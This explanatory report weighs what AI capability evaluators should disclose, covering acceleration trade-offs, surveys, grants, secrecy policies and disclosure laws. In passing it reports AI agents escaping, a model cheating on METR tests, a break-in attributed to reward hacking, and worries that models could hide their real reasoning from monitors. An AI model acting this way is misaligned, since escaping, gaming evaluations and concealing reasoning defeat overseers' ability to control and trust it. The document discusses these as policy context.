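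### Trading early days for late ones

Christiano first considered the case where the published information did help people build better agents. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models but, he suspected, far less on agents, so easy improvements to agents remained. Making them early would leave fewer for companies to find later, when they would be spending heavily. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would later slow it by half a day.

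AGI would still arrive half a day sooner. But the lost day would come early, and the half day regained would come when AI systems were already powerful. Christiano thought a day at that stage would be worth about twice as much, because safety researchers could study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. Let *c* be the share of the day given back and *v* the value of a late day, measured in present days. The net effect of one day's acceleration is then

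*cv* − 1.

With Christiano's guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the gain and the loss cancel. But he was sympathetic to any value of *c* from 0 to 0.9, and he thought time for making policy was gaining value even faster than time for research. He expected several more doublings, and two would make *v* equal to 4.

| Share of the day given back (*c*) | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
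| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration breaks even when *c*, the number of late days gained for each present day lost, equals 1/*v*, where *v* is the value of a late day relative to a present one. If a late day is worth two present ones, Christiano's range for *c* means that each day of acceleration has a net effect between losing one present day and gaining four-fifths of one. Nobody has measured *c* or *v*. Christiano said he would hesitate to speed up agents on purpose, but he used the calculation to argue that doing so by accident was less harmful than people feared.

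Both numbers have probably fallen since 2023. Christiano notes in a footnote that *c* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings AGI a day closer. It is above zero in areas with little past investment and below zero in areas with a lot. Agents are no longer neglected, since OpenAI alone now runs them for several workdays per researcher per day. The value of a late day relative to a present one also falls as the late period gets closer. If *c* were now 0.2 and *v* were 1.5, a day's acceleration would mean a net loss of 0.7 of a day. An evaluator who relied on the 2023 cancellation today would probably be making a mistake.

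### Five to ten times the cost

Christiano's main argument, which doesn't depend on the cancellation, was that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk of catastrophe by tens of percent. A company that underestimates its model may guard it too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use. He thought officials respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it caused. By that guess, if better understanding cut the risk by 20%, the acceleration would add back 2% to 4%.

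He thought publishing would accelerate AI only slightly, partly because enthusiasm for AI had diminishing returns. People trying to build more powerful models were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so exciting a few more people would add little. Policy seemed more responsive to consensus and clarity. Outsiders would also learn more than insiders from published results, because people who work with language models every day already have a feel for what they can do.

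Christiano also thought that progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, and had depended little on detailed knowledge of models' weaknesses. Several people tended to discover the same useful tricks independently. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several had discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He complained that when people described their worst fears about acceleration, the causes they named would together explain far more than 100% of the variation in the pace of progress.

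The claim about insiders has held up well, given how closely OpenAI now tracks its own agents' failures. The claim about policy is harder to assess. Christiano expected capability information to be a very important influence on governments unless there was a major "warning shot", such as an AI system taking over a data centre. OpenAI's agents came close to that when they escaped in July 2026. Officials who have seen such an incident may have less need for a score than they did in 2023, but they still need some way to judge how much worse the next incident could be.

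If the benefits were a third of what Christiano thought and the costs were three times as large, the ratio of benefits to costs would fall from between 5 and 10 to between 0.6 and 1.1. Errors of that size are easy to make in a wild guess. Still, he argued persuasively that silence is not a safe default, because keeping the public ignorant of AI capabilities could itself end in catastrophe.

### Momentum and what others would have done

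One reader of the essay thought Christiano had the effect of early investment backwards, because work on agents now would make people better at building them and so help them get more out of stronger models later. In the formula, this effect makes *c* negative. If a day of acceleration now caused another 0.3 days of acceleration later, the total loss at *v* = 2 would be 1.6 days.

Christiano had heard this argument before and thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. He thought the world would have been safer if someone had spent $250 million to train GPT-4 in 2012, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. In his view, further progress would then have been expensive, slow and easier to regulate.

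Developments since then suggest that momentum matters more than he thought. Companies now use agents to do AI research, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this is already speeding up progress. Agents also earn money that pays for more chips. Chip shortages work against this, as Christiano expected. On this evidence, *c* for work on agents in 2023 was probably near the bottom of his range, or below it.

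Another reader argued that the main question is what would have happened without the evaluators. If hobbyists are about to build a crude autonomous agent anyway, an evaluator who builds one first, under controlled conditions, does little harm and learns something. Building a better agent than anyone else would have tried to build is much harder to defend. The reader admitted, however, that nobody knows in advance what other people will try.

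OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described some of ARC Evals' evaluations, and the description inspired Toran Bruce Richards to create Auto-GPT, an early open agent. ARC Evals disclosed this in August 2023 in *Managing risks of our own work*. The team thought someone would probably have built something similar soon, because LangChain, another toolkit for agents, had appeared independently before the team published its work. Christiano added that such tools became popular before they really worked. Auto-GPT is still a documented case of an evaluation prompting work on capabilities, even though the description contained no code or scores that a rival could use.

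The team had left complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its August 1 report. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes how Thomas Broadley wrote his own agent and reproduced results from the report within about a month. Broadley hesitated to release his code in case it sped up the development of agents, although he believed that all his techniques were already available online. METR later included his agent in a public set of tools. Withholding the details evidently didn't stop a capable programmer for long, so publishing them would have done little to accelerate progress.

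### Whether agents stayed legible

Another reason Christiano worried less about better agents was that he considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents he had in mind split a task into steps a person could understand and passed results along in plain language, so an overseer could read what they were doing. They could also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which would be less capable of deceiving anyone.

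Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay like this. He expected developers to train them end to end by reinforcement learning in complicated environments, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model, where nobody could read it. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgments, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep growing.

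In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a researcher at METR, describes how the organization runs recent models. The model reads its instructions and the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, uses a tool to act, then repeats the cycle. It takes roughly 10 to 50 actions on longer tasks, and in many setups models propose several actions, review them and choose the best. The faster rise of reasoning models on Epoch AI's index suggests that written reasoning has become more important.

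But Habryka was right about training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in practice environments, and the effect has been much more than marginal. Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score its work. That turned out to be badly wrong, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face show.

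It is less clear whether the models' reasoning is still readable. When the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, said in *The most important graph in AI right now* that they were poor at reasoning "except for out loud in English", which people can monitor. She thought this might soon change. Rein worries that during very rapid progress a model could write reassuring thoughts while doing its real reasoning where nobody can detect it.

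The case for sharing scores still holds despite these failures. Habryka thought in 2023 that sharing information about capabilities was still good overall, and Christiano said that either of his two reasons was enough on its own. The case for sharing agent designs is weaker. One admirer of the essay concluded from it that techniques for training base models are bad to share, but that prompts, agent software and even further training that bring out stronger abilities are fine. That rule depended on agents being safer than other kinds of AI, and there is now much less reason to believe that they are.

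### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano believed that most researchers who think about AI safety favored sharing, and he said he would become more skeptical if most turned out to oppose it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem he was guarding against. When several people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone, someone will act more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting.

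Suppose five groups each have a copy of a test that would do more harm than good if published. Each group has a 20% chance of misjudging the test and publishing it, independently of the others. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is 67%. If the groups followed a majority vote instead, at least three would have to misjudge the test for it to be published, and the chance of publication would fall to about 6%.

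Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. The principle doesn't require giving every group a veto. If each of the five groups independently had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial test, vetoes would block it 67% of the time. Voting helps less when groups share mistakes, as they may well in a small field where people read the same essays and hire each other's staff. If all five always made the same judgment, a harmful test would be published 20% of the time under any of these rules.

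The curse also complicates the argument that someone else would have published anyway. Each of the five groups could publish because it expects another to do so, and all five could be right. Restraint would then prevent publication only if all five groups held back.

In August 2023, ARC Evals' best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk and that most of the relevant people would approve. But some people who had reviewed a draft had significant concerns, and the team decided to err on the side of caution for the time being.

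### Cotra's survey

Before Open Philanthropy began a new program to fund measurements of language models, Ajeya Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She wanted to know whether most of them would stop the program if they could. Thirty replied by September 2023.

| Overall view of the program | Respondents |
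|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were more mixed. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Only five people gave a final answer other than positive or lean positive, so most of the 11 must have come to at least lean in favor. Twenty-five of the 30 rated their own independence as 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

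Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the program, 25 of the 47, a majority, would still have been in favor. The respondents who agreed to be named included Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the curse, and Christiano, who is married to Cotra. Cotra disclosed the marriage and barred ARC Evals from applying for the money.

Four people let Cotra publish their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, was positive, though not confident that the program would do more good than harm. He was about as sure of it as he ever was about AI strategy, and he saw a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do. Jonathan Uesato was also positive, and even surer about tests for dangerous capabilities, which he thought were easier to interpret and less likely to advance AI in general.

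Habryka leaned in favor, but his view depended on how much research into more capable agents the program paid for. A $5 million training run that taught language models to act in many game environments seemed bad to him, while training projects costing less than about $1 million were probably good. He was more confident that slowing AI down is good.

Nate Soares, whose overall answer was "no idea," made the most serious objection. He saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security and miss the real problems. Even if they worked, he knew of no workable plan for responding when they found dangerous capabilities. He thought it more useful to start setting hard limits on AI capabilities immediately, and said that evaluations could help people set and enforce those limits. The 2026 proposals for pacing AI development are closer to that use than anything described for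 the program in 2023. The one respondent who leaned negative didn't publish any reasons.

Cotra herself chose whom to ask, though she tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from several schools of thought. Her email told them she had concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm from faster progress, and it linked to a page of her arguments. She also asked them to ignore other uses of the money. A neutral description might have drawn more doubts, although people this sure of their own independence may have answered the same way regardless.

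A greater limitation is that the survey covered only one plan to fund new measurements, before anyone had built them. Someone could favor that plan and still oppose publishing a particular agent design or a score with a credible threshold for AGI. The survey does show that a funder who went ahead in 2023 wasn't acting against the views of the people most worried about AI.

### What the program paid for

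Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make skeptics take the danger more seriously and a low score would reassure worried experts for a while. Existing tests had failed at this. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, skeptical and worried experts made much the same predictions about scores on tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but still disagreed about the risk. The new tests therefore had to include realistic tasks so difficult and consequential that success would clearly matter.

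The program had granted $25 million when it closed in July 2024. The table lists five of the grants, based on notices such as Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and records such as Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*.

| Recipient | What the project measures | Grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
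| Stanford University | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University | AI research and development | $863,143 | Longterm Wiki |
| University of Illinois | Hacking | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | Longterm Wiki |

The projects at Stanford and Princeton show the conflict most clearly. Officials can use a good test of AI research ability to see when AI may begin to speed up its own development, but developers can use the same test to improve that ability. The hacking tests raise more of a concern about misuse. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for a webinar about the program, suggested that researchers could sometimes limit the risk by not releasing a benchmark.

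Open Philanthropy refused to fund projects whose main aim was to build better agents. It accepted that some grantees might improve agent design a little along the way, because measuring what models can do requires a reasonably good agent. In July 2024 the pseudonymous critic defun complained in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan's project at Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. Graham Neubig's project at Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a benchmark of office work on the web. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company building an open-source software agent.

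Both grants were for benchmarks, so the complaint doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for the agents. But a grant can still free a professor's time for other work, and people who build agents can use a good benchmark to test them. A commenter named Owen replied that a funder can easily check whether a grantee has produced a good benchmark, and that the work might even take the professors' attention away from agents. He expected that developers would use the new benchmarks in place of others that were about as good, while people trying to understand AI would get something they otherwise wouldn't have had. He was still mildly skeptical of the grants because he suspected that most such projects produce something underwhelming.

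If Owen's suspicion was right, the grants did little harm as well as little good. Open Philanthropy evidently wasn't discouraged, because in February 2025 it opened a new round of funding for capability evaluations, this time also covering research on how to evaluate models well and how to give outsiders access to them. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records another $265,000 that April for the professor who had led the Illinois project.

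### Second thoughts in 2026

Opinion in the same community was less favorable when the question came up again. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Guthmann (2026) asked whether benchmarking did more good than harm on average. He listed several benefits, including better forecasts, tools for verifying treaties, and knowing when to raise the alarm and which defenses to build. He weighed these against faster development and doubts about whether the United States and China wanted to cooperate or whether a score could create much political pressure. He was unsure whether benchmarks would increase or reduce investment.

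Michael Dickens called acceleration "the biggest con by far". He doubted that anyone with power would respond to an alarming result, and cited cases in which companies had released their models despite such results. He guessed that politicians cared more about abilities they could see for themselves. Nick Laing thought benchmarking was probably harmful on balance, and that only an obvious jump in ability or an accident that affected the public would lead to action.

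Three people in a forum thread are much weaker evidence of expert opinion than Cotra's 30 respondents. But Laing's prediction fits fairly well with what happened the following July, when an accident did more than any score to prompt calls for a slowdown. Guthmann's point about treaties has also become stronger, because the pacing plans that followed the accident can't work unless someone measures what companies are doing.

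In *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 24, 2026), an evaluator who had written one of METR's tasks said they were now "less proud" of that work and thought the time-horizon chart increased the risk from AI. The best evidence came from two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who had cited METR's data in January and called agents' improvement on long tasks the exponential trend most worth betting on. The evaluator argued that investors and AI companies could use the chart more readily than the public could. The evaluator preferred measurements with implications for how AI should develop, such as tests of whether people can monitor a model, but acknowledged that the chart also seemed to inform governments and was unsure of the overall verdict.

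The essay also compares METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Gordon Moore said it had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. AI companies might come to treat METR's curve the same way.

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the chart sped up progress. Rein recalls that a colleague drew the first version in December 2024, using only that year's models, and found a doubling time of four months. METR published its paper the following March, with a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019. The four-month rate has predicted later models better. The faster pace therefore began before companies could see the chart, and anyone who planned around the published seven-month figure would have expected slower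 progress than occurred. But Moore's law mainly set a minimum pace, and the chart could still be doing the same by discouraging some company from slowing down.

A METR staff member, speaking personally, has described the signs that would appear if the chart's main effect were to speed up AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked plans would show companies aiming for a 16-hour time horizon by a certain quarter. The staff member saw none of these signs. Companies already believed that AI might soon improve itself, and METR wanted the public to know that they did. A researcher at a leading lab agreed that outsiders overestimate how much labs care about benchmarks, and said that the lab's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR's. Both had reasons to play down the chart's influence, but the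 signs the staff member described are specific enough for outsiders to look for.

METR uses its own chart to judge how concerned to be about AI progress. Rein said that its researchers would be "a lot more concerned" if time horizons reached about 40 hours, or one working week, because companies might then be able to hand weeks of research to AI. He called this a rough heuristic and had become less sure of it after an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. The best models reached a time horizon of roughly 40 hours in November 2026.

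Nobody appears to have repeated Cotra's survey since then. A new survey should ask separately about tests, scores and agent designs, because events of the past three years have weakened the case for sharing agent designs much more than the case for sharing scores.

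## What to disclose, to whom and when

An evaluator can share a score with one group and the test with another, at different times, and keep the elicitation method private. To decide what to share, it needs to know what harm each could do if misused. A 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on how test results should guide a developer's decisions lists four kinds of material from dangerous-capability tests that could spread those capabilities or lead to their earlier development.

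### Four kinds of hazardous material

Results are hazardous because they can prove that a new offensive technology works. A government that reads them may start a weapons or hacking programme, or find a new way to repress its citizens, even if the report contains no instructions.

Test datasets are hazardous because someone else could train a model on them. With an ordinary test, the main harm is that the model's score no longer reliably measures its ability. But training a model on good answers about planning a biological attack could also teach it to help plan one.

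Publishing elicitation techniques would help a malicious user get the same behaviour from a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues advise the most caution about techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find. There is little reason to withhold a prompt that anybody would try in the first hour.

The last kind is a trained model. Evaluators sometimes train a model to be dangerous so that they can study it. Shevlane and colleagues are less worried when the evaluator only applies a standard method to an existing model. They compare work that would itself count as a research contribution to gain-of-function research in virology, which deliberately makes viruses more dangerous, and they think such work may need very high security.

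They treat rivalry between developers as a separate problem. A company that sees a competitor's results before release may rush out its own model, so they suggest that developers mostly share information about their models' misbehaviour rather than their capabilities. Under their policy, a company would promptly report unexpected alignment problems, describing its training only in outline unless a particular method had caused the problem. It would also report when a model passed certain dangerous-capability thresholds, set high enough to reveal little detail, and would give more detail only after deploying the model.

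Reporting when a company passes a threshold can still reveal how fast it is progressing. Suppose a company reports passing 40% on a test in March and 60% in July. Rivals can work out that it is gaining about five points a month and guess when it will reach 80%. Using fewer thresholds, set further apart, would hide this rate better but give less warning.

Apollo Research argues that developers should report earlier, sharing signs of an approaching dangerous capability as soon as they find them, before deployment and well before the model reaches a red line. The two proposals conflict only if the same people receive both kinds of report. A company could tell a government agency about the early signs and tell its competitors only when a model reaches the high threshold.

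### Two experiments in secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, went much further. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to fears about the misuse of AI research.

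Soares explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but can't make the calculation faster, so an insight like that would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take a very long time to find out.

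He also thought secrecy would help researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. With secrecy as the default, they could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues without worrying about its effects until they wanted to make it public. Soares admitted that this would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems. The policy allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a new researcher reports that the institute had agreed to exempt their research agenda.

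By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2023 the institute turned to policy and public communication, where it considers candour a good default. Its Technical Governance Team now posts its reports openly, including a draft international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. Outsiders cannot judge whether secrecy contributed to the failure because they cannot read the unpublished work.

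MIRI's reasoning doesn't carry over well to measures of progress. An evaluator knows roughly what people will learn from a score, whereas a theorist may have no idea what a result will be good for in ten years. Most of a measure's value also comes from what other people do when they learn the result, while a theory can be useful even if only its discoverers have it.

The AI startup Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) addresses the same worry by sorting projects into secret ones, which only listed individuals may know about, private ones, which staff may share with certain groups, and public ones. Any technical project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities starts as secret. Even the company's interest in a published technique for faster training counts as sensitive, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique. Project members may release something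 only if they all agree and persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders, which is a sensible guard against the unilateralist's curse.

According to the policy, if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. The same reasoning applies to confidential reports to governments. If 200 officials and contractors read a report and each is 99% reliable, the chance that it stays secret is 13%.

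By the company's own later account, many people said they supported the policy, but no other organization publicly committed to a similar one.

### Telling defenders first

A middle course is to tell the people who can reduce a danger before telling everybody else. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before the public. In the proposed scheme, someone who finds a dangerous capability, such as a developer or independent researcher, sends evidence of it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to defenders, including government agencies, other AI companies and firms that rent out computing power. In one hypothetical case, a company finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and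 the government and AI developers use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

Vague definitions could undermine this. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies may flood the coordinator with trivial reports to avoid liability, or report too little if they fear their legal protection won't cover a report. They also found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI models. The reporting they hoped to improve was mandatory under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

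Project Glasswing followed much the same sequence in 2026, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. This approach worked acceptably for software flaws because the defenders were easy to identify. An article in War on the Rocks points out that government and industry have no comparable arrangement for sharing information about biological risks.

Automated AI research is an even harder case, because no company or agency can protect the world from faster AI progress the way a software maker can patch a flaw. The closest equivalent to a defender is a regulator that can demand precautions, or a safety team that can change its plans. An advanced laboratory can still use a confidential channel to inform them without alerting a rival, which is the advantage Ding describes.

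### Secret questions and a public design

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4's results on problems from a programming contest as a sign of training on test questions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. They recommend keeping a benchmark's content secret while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

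Their main precedent is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its owner guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The owner of an AGI metric could similarly publish evidence on whether models with higher scores do better at real work.

Keeping test questions secret is harder with AI models than with students. A student forgets most of an exam, but an evaluator who tests a model over the internet must send every question to the developer's computers, which may store it. NIST avoids this in its face-recognition tests by having companies submit their algorithms while it keeps the images. Leading AI developers are unlikely to hand over their models, so evaluators have to replace questions regularly or rely on developers' promises not to store them.

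Truong and colleagues would also hide the rules for combining answers into a total score. Economic theory gives this some support, because under certain conditions a developer that doesn't know how much each part of a test counts will spread its effort across all of them. Truong and colleagues point to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, whose scoring formula is public. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest.

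Hiding an AGI metric's weights seems a mistake. Reynolds and others could challenge the total score in the 2025 definition only because its weights and separate scores were public. An evaluator can keep the test questions secret and still publish the weights and separate scores, so that people can argue about what a score of 57% means.

Secret questions also require people to trust whoever holds them. Scale AI, for example, ran leaderboards with undisclosed questions and sold training data to AI companies. A client's model might do well because the data the client bought resembled the test, and outsiders couldn't check this without seeing the questions.

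### Answers in code

An evaluator can also publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers, using a method borrowed from password storage. A well-run website stores a hash of a user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse, and the website checks whether the password entered at the next login produces the same code.

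In a test of this kind, experts write questions and hash their answers. They also answer each other's questions and hash those answers, and an auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes match. The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading their answers. Once the auditor publishes the questions and hashes, any developer can hash its own model's answers and count the matches.

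The method works only for short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. An answer must also be hard to guess. Suppose it is one of 10,000 chemicals, and the hash is deliberately slow, taking a minute per guess on one processor core. Trying them all would take a week on one core but less than two hours on 100 cores. If a mediocre model could narrow the list to 100 likely answers, one core could try those in less than two hours. The method also leaves the questions readable and does not stop a developer from lying about its score.

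This works much better for a test of virology facts than for a test of AI research, where the answer might be a working program or a new training method.

### Reporting everything except the dangerous details

Most developers publish reports on their models' dangerous capabilities, but they often leave out basic information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for these reports, starting with those on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under the checklist, a developer should give the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the elicitation techniques, the uncertainty in the scores and how people did on the same test. It should also state in advance what result would show that the model is dangerous or safe, and report any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

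The omissions can mislead readers. OpenAI, for example, changed an existing laboratory-protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions before reporting o3's result on it. The change probably improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about it would have compared o3's score with results from the original version. The checklist covers only how well a company reports a test, so a weak but well-documented test could still satisfy it.

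The checklist includes details of elicitation and predictions of near-term performance. For a measure of progress toward AGI, both would give rivals information that a cautious evaluator might want to withhold. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust both organizations, but the independent body isn't selling the model.

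### What the law requires

Legislators have adopted a similar division, with summaries for the public and more detail for officials. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, overseen by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

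| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | The safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | The same documents as in California |
| For officials only | The full framework and model report | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, every quarter |
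| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |

The details for California and New York come mainly from PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which in New York means those with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

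Neither state requires a company to publish a score on any particular test. An analysis for the California State Assembly found that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply without giving half the details on the STREAM checklist.

California also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

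California and New York both exempt incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. California's officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York will publish anonymized, combined information about incidents each year from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

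The confidential summaries matter most for automated AI research, because a company would use a model for research long before selling it. Officials get the summaries only quarterly, which is fairly slow. At the pace METR has recently measured, the length of task that models can finish grows by almost 80% in a quarter. Voters, who have the strongest claim to know about this kind of progress, don't see the summaries.

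### Assessors inside the companies

Two private arrangements from late 2026 give outsiders a closer view than either state does. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These terms are an improvement, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol that summer.

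The terms on redaction and delay matter because a company that can't block a report can still weaken it by removing the number that makes the finding alarming, or by delaying publication until after a product launch. METR's redacted November study of Anthropic still included its estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving, which suggests that redaction needn't hide the main result.

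### One measure, five decisions

Suppose the imagined nonprofit has built a measure of automated AI research, consisting of 100 projects that would each take a skilled person about a week. The nonprofit and a developer have agreed on extra precautions for any model that scores 50% or higher, and the developer's new, unreleased model scores 57%.

| Material | Who gains from it | Who could misuse it | A reasonable release |
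|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold result: the model has passed 50% | Regulators, other companies' safety teams, voters | Rivals, as a sign that the developer is ahead | Regulators at once; the public within weeks |
| Score: 57%, with its uncertainty | Auditors and forecasters | Rivals judging the size of the gap | Auditors at once; the public when the model comes out |
| Trend over several models | Legislators, ministries, safety researchers | Investors, and executives who use it as a target | The public, using released models only |
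| Task items | Evaluators checking the test | Developers who want practice material for their agents | A few examples for the public; the rest for an independent institute |
| Elicitation method | Evaluators who might otherwise underestimate models | Any developer building research agents | Trusted evaluators only, until it is out of date |

The threshold result is worth publishing early because the precautions depend on it. Rivals would learn little from it, since they can already guess from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures that automated research is possible. For the public, a result from a nonprofit rather than the developer would be new. A delay of a few weeks would give the developer time to put the precautions in place, but the publication date should be fixed beforehand so that the developer can't keep extending the delay.

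Once people know that the model has passed the threshold, the exact score adds little to the public's understanding. But it could matter a good deal to a rival scoring 54% or 30%. After release, the rival can test the model, so there is much less reason to keep the score secret.

Leaving out unreleased models would delay the published trend, perhaps by several months. A regulator could instead publish the best score at any company without naming the company, much as New York plans to do with incidents. But with only three or four leading developers, this wouldn't hide much. A company with a lower score would know that one of two or three rivals is ahead, and could probably guess which.

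Withholding the task items mainly protects the test, since a large developer could easily commission its own set. Paying people $100 an hour to do each project once would cost about $400,000, and designing the projects might bring the total to $4 million. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in an average hour of the third quarter. A small developer, however, might find the nonprofit's projects useful for training its agents.

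Elicitation is the most hazardous item here, whereas the obvious danger in tests of biological knowledge is the questions and answers. Intology's software raised Opus 5's score on PostTrainBench by more than ten points. A method that produces such a gain in a test of AI research might well immediately improve a company's own research agents.

If the nonprofit withholds the method, other evaluators may test similar models badly and report that they are safe. The nonprofit could reduce this risk by sharing the method with a few evaluators who have agreed not to pass it on. By Conjecture's arithmetic, this group should be five or ten people rather than a hundred.

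### What outsiders can't check

With selective release, the public has to accept conclusions without seeing how the evaluator reached them. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. If METR had announced only whether the model had passed 40 hours, the answer would have depended on that counting rule, and outsiders couldn't have questioned it. Publishing the scoring rules is therefore essential even when the score stays secret, and it helps rivals very little.

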